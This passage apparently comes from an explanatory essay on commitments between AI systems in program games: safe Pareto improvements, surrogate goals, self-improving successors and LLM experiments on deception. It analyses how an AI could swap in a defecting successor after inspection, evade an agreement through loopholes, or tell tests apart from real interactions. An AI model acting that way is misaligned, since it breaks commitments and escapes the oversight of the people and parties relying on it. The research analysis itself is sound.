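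In the example, each side can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Both getting 3 is therefore an equilibrium, but so is an arrangement in which B always cooperates and A defects half the time, which gives A 3.5 and B 1.5. A's program enforces this by always defecting unless B's program follows the arrangement. B gets 1.5 by following it and only 1 by refusing. A could even defect two-thirds of the time, which would give A 3.67 and B 1.

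Conditional commitments thus turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a bargaining problem in which each side wants to publish its demand first. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if B's program always defects, no program that A submits can earn A more than 1.

There is some evidence that players would avoid that outcome. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations that used eight different programs, where programs that earned more than the average became more common. Every population ended up cooperating fully. When they used ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. But neither set included a program that held out for an unequal bargain, so the simulations provide little evidence about how greedy players would choose among the many cooperative equilibria.

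### Making a clash less destructive

Two sides that can't agree on a bargain may still agree to limit the damage. In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the players bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AIs, A and B, negotiating over which values to give a joint successor. A demands that its values make up 50%. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. In the safer version, both AIs make the same demands but have agreed that if the talks fail, they will fight for control without doomsday devices. Neither has reduced its demand or accepted the other's idea of fairness.

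Suppose each AI values full control at 100, a fight without the device at 20 and doomsday at 0. The agreement then gives each AI 20 instead of 0. The AIs could do still better by simulating the fight and honouring the result. DiGiovanni mentions a historical precedent, single combat, in which champions fought in place of armies.

However, a milder clash makes a greedy demand less risky. Suppose B can demand 50, which A will certainly accept, or 80, which A may refuse. If a clash gives B nothing, demanding 80 is worthwhile only if A is more than 62.5% likely to give in, but if a clash gives B 20, the threshold falls to 50%. A can foresee this and may refuse to make the clash milder.

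DiGiovanni's main answer is that each side should take part only if its rival's demands are the same as they would have been had that side stayed out. Some researchers favour a stricter test, under which a side's demands should be the same as if it had known from the start that its rival would stay out. An AI that demands 60% whether or not its rival takes part passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the rival would stay out.

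*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each player would choose to take part in a safe Pareto improvement. No player then ends up worse off than if it had given in completely to the others' demands. But the players must commit independently and be able to check how a rival's program would have responded to commitments they didn't make. And they must not expect a rival who stays out to bargain harder against those who take part. The CLR agenda lists all three assumptions as open problems. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but fears that hasty commitments could make this impossible.

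In another kind of safe Pareto improvement, an AI could give its successor a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant only to attract threats. For example, the successor might mind the deletion of a meaningless file slightly more than the destruction of its data centres. A blackmailer that found deletion easier would threaten the file, and if it carried out the threat, only the file would be lost. But the successor must give in to threats against the file as often as it would otherwise have given in to threats against the data centres, or the blackmailer will threaten the data centres instead.

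### When a successor replaces the program

Everything so far assumes that the program one side inspects is the program that runs. A self-improving AI might replace its program after the inspection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other player sees, the only equilibria are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is then mutual defection, however sophisticated the programs are.

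Imperfect detection may be enough to deter A from replacing its program with a successor that defects. Suppose B's program notices the replacement in time to defect too with probability *d*. A's expected payoff from the replacement is then 4(1 − *d*) + *d* = 4 − 3*d*, which exceeds the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation only if *d* is below one-third. But if self-improvement raised the payoff from successful betrayal from 4 to 10, B would need at least a 78% chance of noticing in time to deter A.

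A successor might also break the commitment even if its predecessor wanted it kept. Suppose each new version has a 95% chance of honouring an agreement that B can no longer leave. B gets 3 if the agreement survives, 0 if it doesn't, and 1 if it never signs. B should therefore sign only if the agreement has at least a one-third chance of surviving, which allows at most 21 replacements. An AI that replaced itself every week would reach that limit in about five months. At 99% reliability, the limit would be 109 replacements. The AI that wants to improve itself also has a reason to solve this problem, because both get 1 if B refuses to sign.

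Companies' managers and policies have successors too. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did lasted less than three years.

Even a successor that keeps its word may find a loophole. The program game has only two choices, so everyone knows what cooperation means. A real agreement might forbid training runs above a certain size. A more capable successor could find a way to get the same result from many small runs, or help build a second AI that had promised nothing.

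A slower AI may also be unable to predict what a faster one will do. A program that searches for proofs up to a fixed length will defect if the shortest proof of its opponent's cooperation exceeds that length, even if the opponent would have cooperated. Duclaux and colleagues found that the outcome of some pairings of very short programs depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. The slower AI could simulate the faster one instead of searching for a proof, but it would need enough computing power to do so before the decision is due.

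The faster AI could avoid this by handing control to a simple program, as in a commitment race, if its rival can read the program. DiGiovanni gives a similar example of subordinate AIs that must follow instructions others can audit.

### What would bind a successor

Nobody has shown how to bind a self-improving AI for many generations, but these failures suggest what a commitment would have to contain:

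- It would cover every system the AI builds, copies or helps to build, and any system that takes over its resources.
- It would specify which results to avoid as well as which methods, so that a harmless rewrite of the code would not end the agreement and a new method would not evade it.
- It would keep the old version in charge until the other side had inspected the new one.
- It would say what happens if the inspectors can't understand the new version, for example that the old one stays in charge.
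- It would give the successor a reason to comply, or put compliance beyond its control.

The last requirement is especially hard to meet because a successor may have different goals. An AI that wanted paper clips could deposit a million of them as security for its promise, but a successor that valued bending metal instead might not care about losing them. Money or computing power would be better security because they are useful for almost any goal. Hardware that physically prevented a breach would work whatever the successor's goals, as long as the successor couldn't get around it.

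Inspection also takes time. An AI that could replace itself every six weeks would lose a quarter of its speed if each inspection added two weeks. A rival that skipped inspections would pull ahead, so both sides would have to accept the delay as part of the same agreement.

### Making a mistake permanent

If successors can't escape a commitment, they can't correct a bad one. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before learning what the other has done. The demands are incompatible, as in a commitment race, and neither successor can lower its own.

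A partial remedy is to let the two sides cancel an agreement only by mutual consent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither side can then leave alone to race, but both can escape a rule that turns out to hurt them both. This doesn't help B if the mistake benefits A. Two AIs that had each demanded 60% would also have to agree on a new division before both could safely give up their old demands.

A rule that seems purely cautious, such as forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, can also cause problems. DiGiovanni points out that if a war between AIs wiped out humanity, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. The developer could allow that one change in such a case, but every exception gives later successors another possible loophole.

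An AI therefore has much stronger reason to make some commitments permanent than others. It is unlikely to regret a mutual ban on doomsday devices, whatever it later learns, but a demand for 60% of a resource depends on guesses about its rivals that may soon prove wrong.

### Language models in program games

It has usually been hard to write programs that can interpret one another's code. In a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, each program received its opponent's source code. According to Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, the top three ignored it and played randomly. Language models can now read ordinary code, which makes such games more practical.

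Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could predict what a program would do. They gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% when they also scrambled variable and function names.

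To see how much accuracy a commitment needs, suppose B cooperates if it judges that A's program will, and defects otherwise. If B judges correctly with probability *a*, A gets 3*a* by submitting a program that cooperates and 4 − 3*a* by submitting one that defects, so cooperating is better if *a* is above two-thirds. At 88% accuracy, cooperating gives A 2.64 and defecting gives 1.36, a comfortable margin. But the strategies in the test came from a public library, and a program written to deceive its reader might be much harder to judge.

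Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. There were ten runs of ten rounds each. In each round, both agents wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous one, and when the new programs played, each also received the other's current code. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where that would help.

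The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. In simulations that used the payoffs to predict which types would spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents that maximised their own score displaced both. Although the programs had full access to their opponent's code, they examined it most in the first round and later responded mainly to the opponent's past behaviour, which is closer to relying on reputation.

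Glass used strategies written in ordinary language instead of code. In this game, one player receives 60 units, reads the other player's written strategy, and then either shares the units equally or keeps them all. Nine strategies competed, and Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each would do when paired with every other strategy and with a copy of itself, which required 81 decisions. A second model agreed with 79 of those decisions, and a third agreed with 78.

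The three highest-scoring strategies shared selectively. The best, which shared only with strategies that would share with it, scored 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4, the two lowest totals. When two copies of the winning strategy meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule. The judge chose sharing, so some of the cooperation was due to the judge's choice. The judge also carried out every strategy faithfully, so the experiment did not test whether an AI would follow the strategy it had published.

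Programs may not need to know everything about each other to cooperate. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs received only a vague signal of which opponent they faced. Programs that cooperated when they were at least 80% sure of facing a suitable partner could sustain full cooperation once the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty. Programs that cooperated only when certain needed complete transparency.

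### Can AI systems read each other's weights?

In these experiments, the models read short programs or written strategies, but a language model's own behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers it learned during training. Feeding one network's weights into another would take far too much computing power, and the numbers have no clear meaning to a reader. Very different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this problem a "representational bottleneck" in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*.

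Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by having language models write their strategies as code that other models can read. But the code binds a model only if something forces the model to run it. The agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment wrote a new program every round, so they could change strategy between rounds.

Present models are therefore far from being able to read each other's weights as code. But two of the methods described above don't require this. Two AIs could check that they are copies by comparing their files, without understanding the weights. They would also have to compare their instructions and tools, and they would stop being copies as soon as either modified itself. Alternatively, an AI or a trusted third party could run the other model and watch what it does, if its developer was willing to share the weights. Duclaux and colleagues warn that such tests can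 deter cheating only if the model can't distinguish them from the real interaction.
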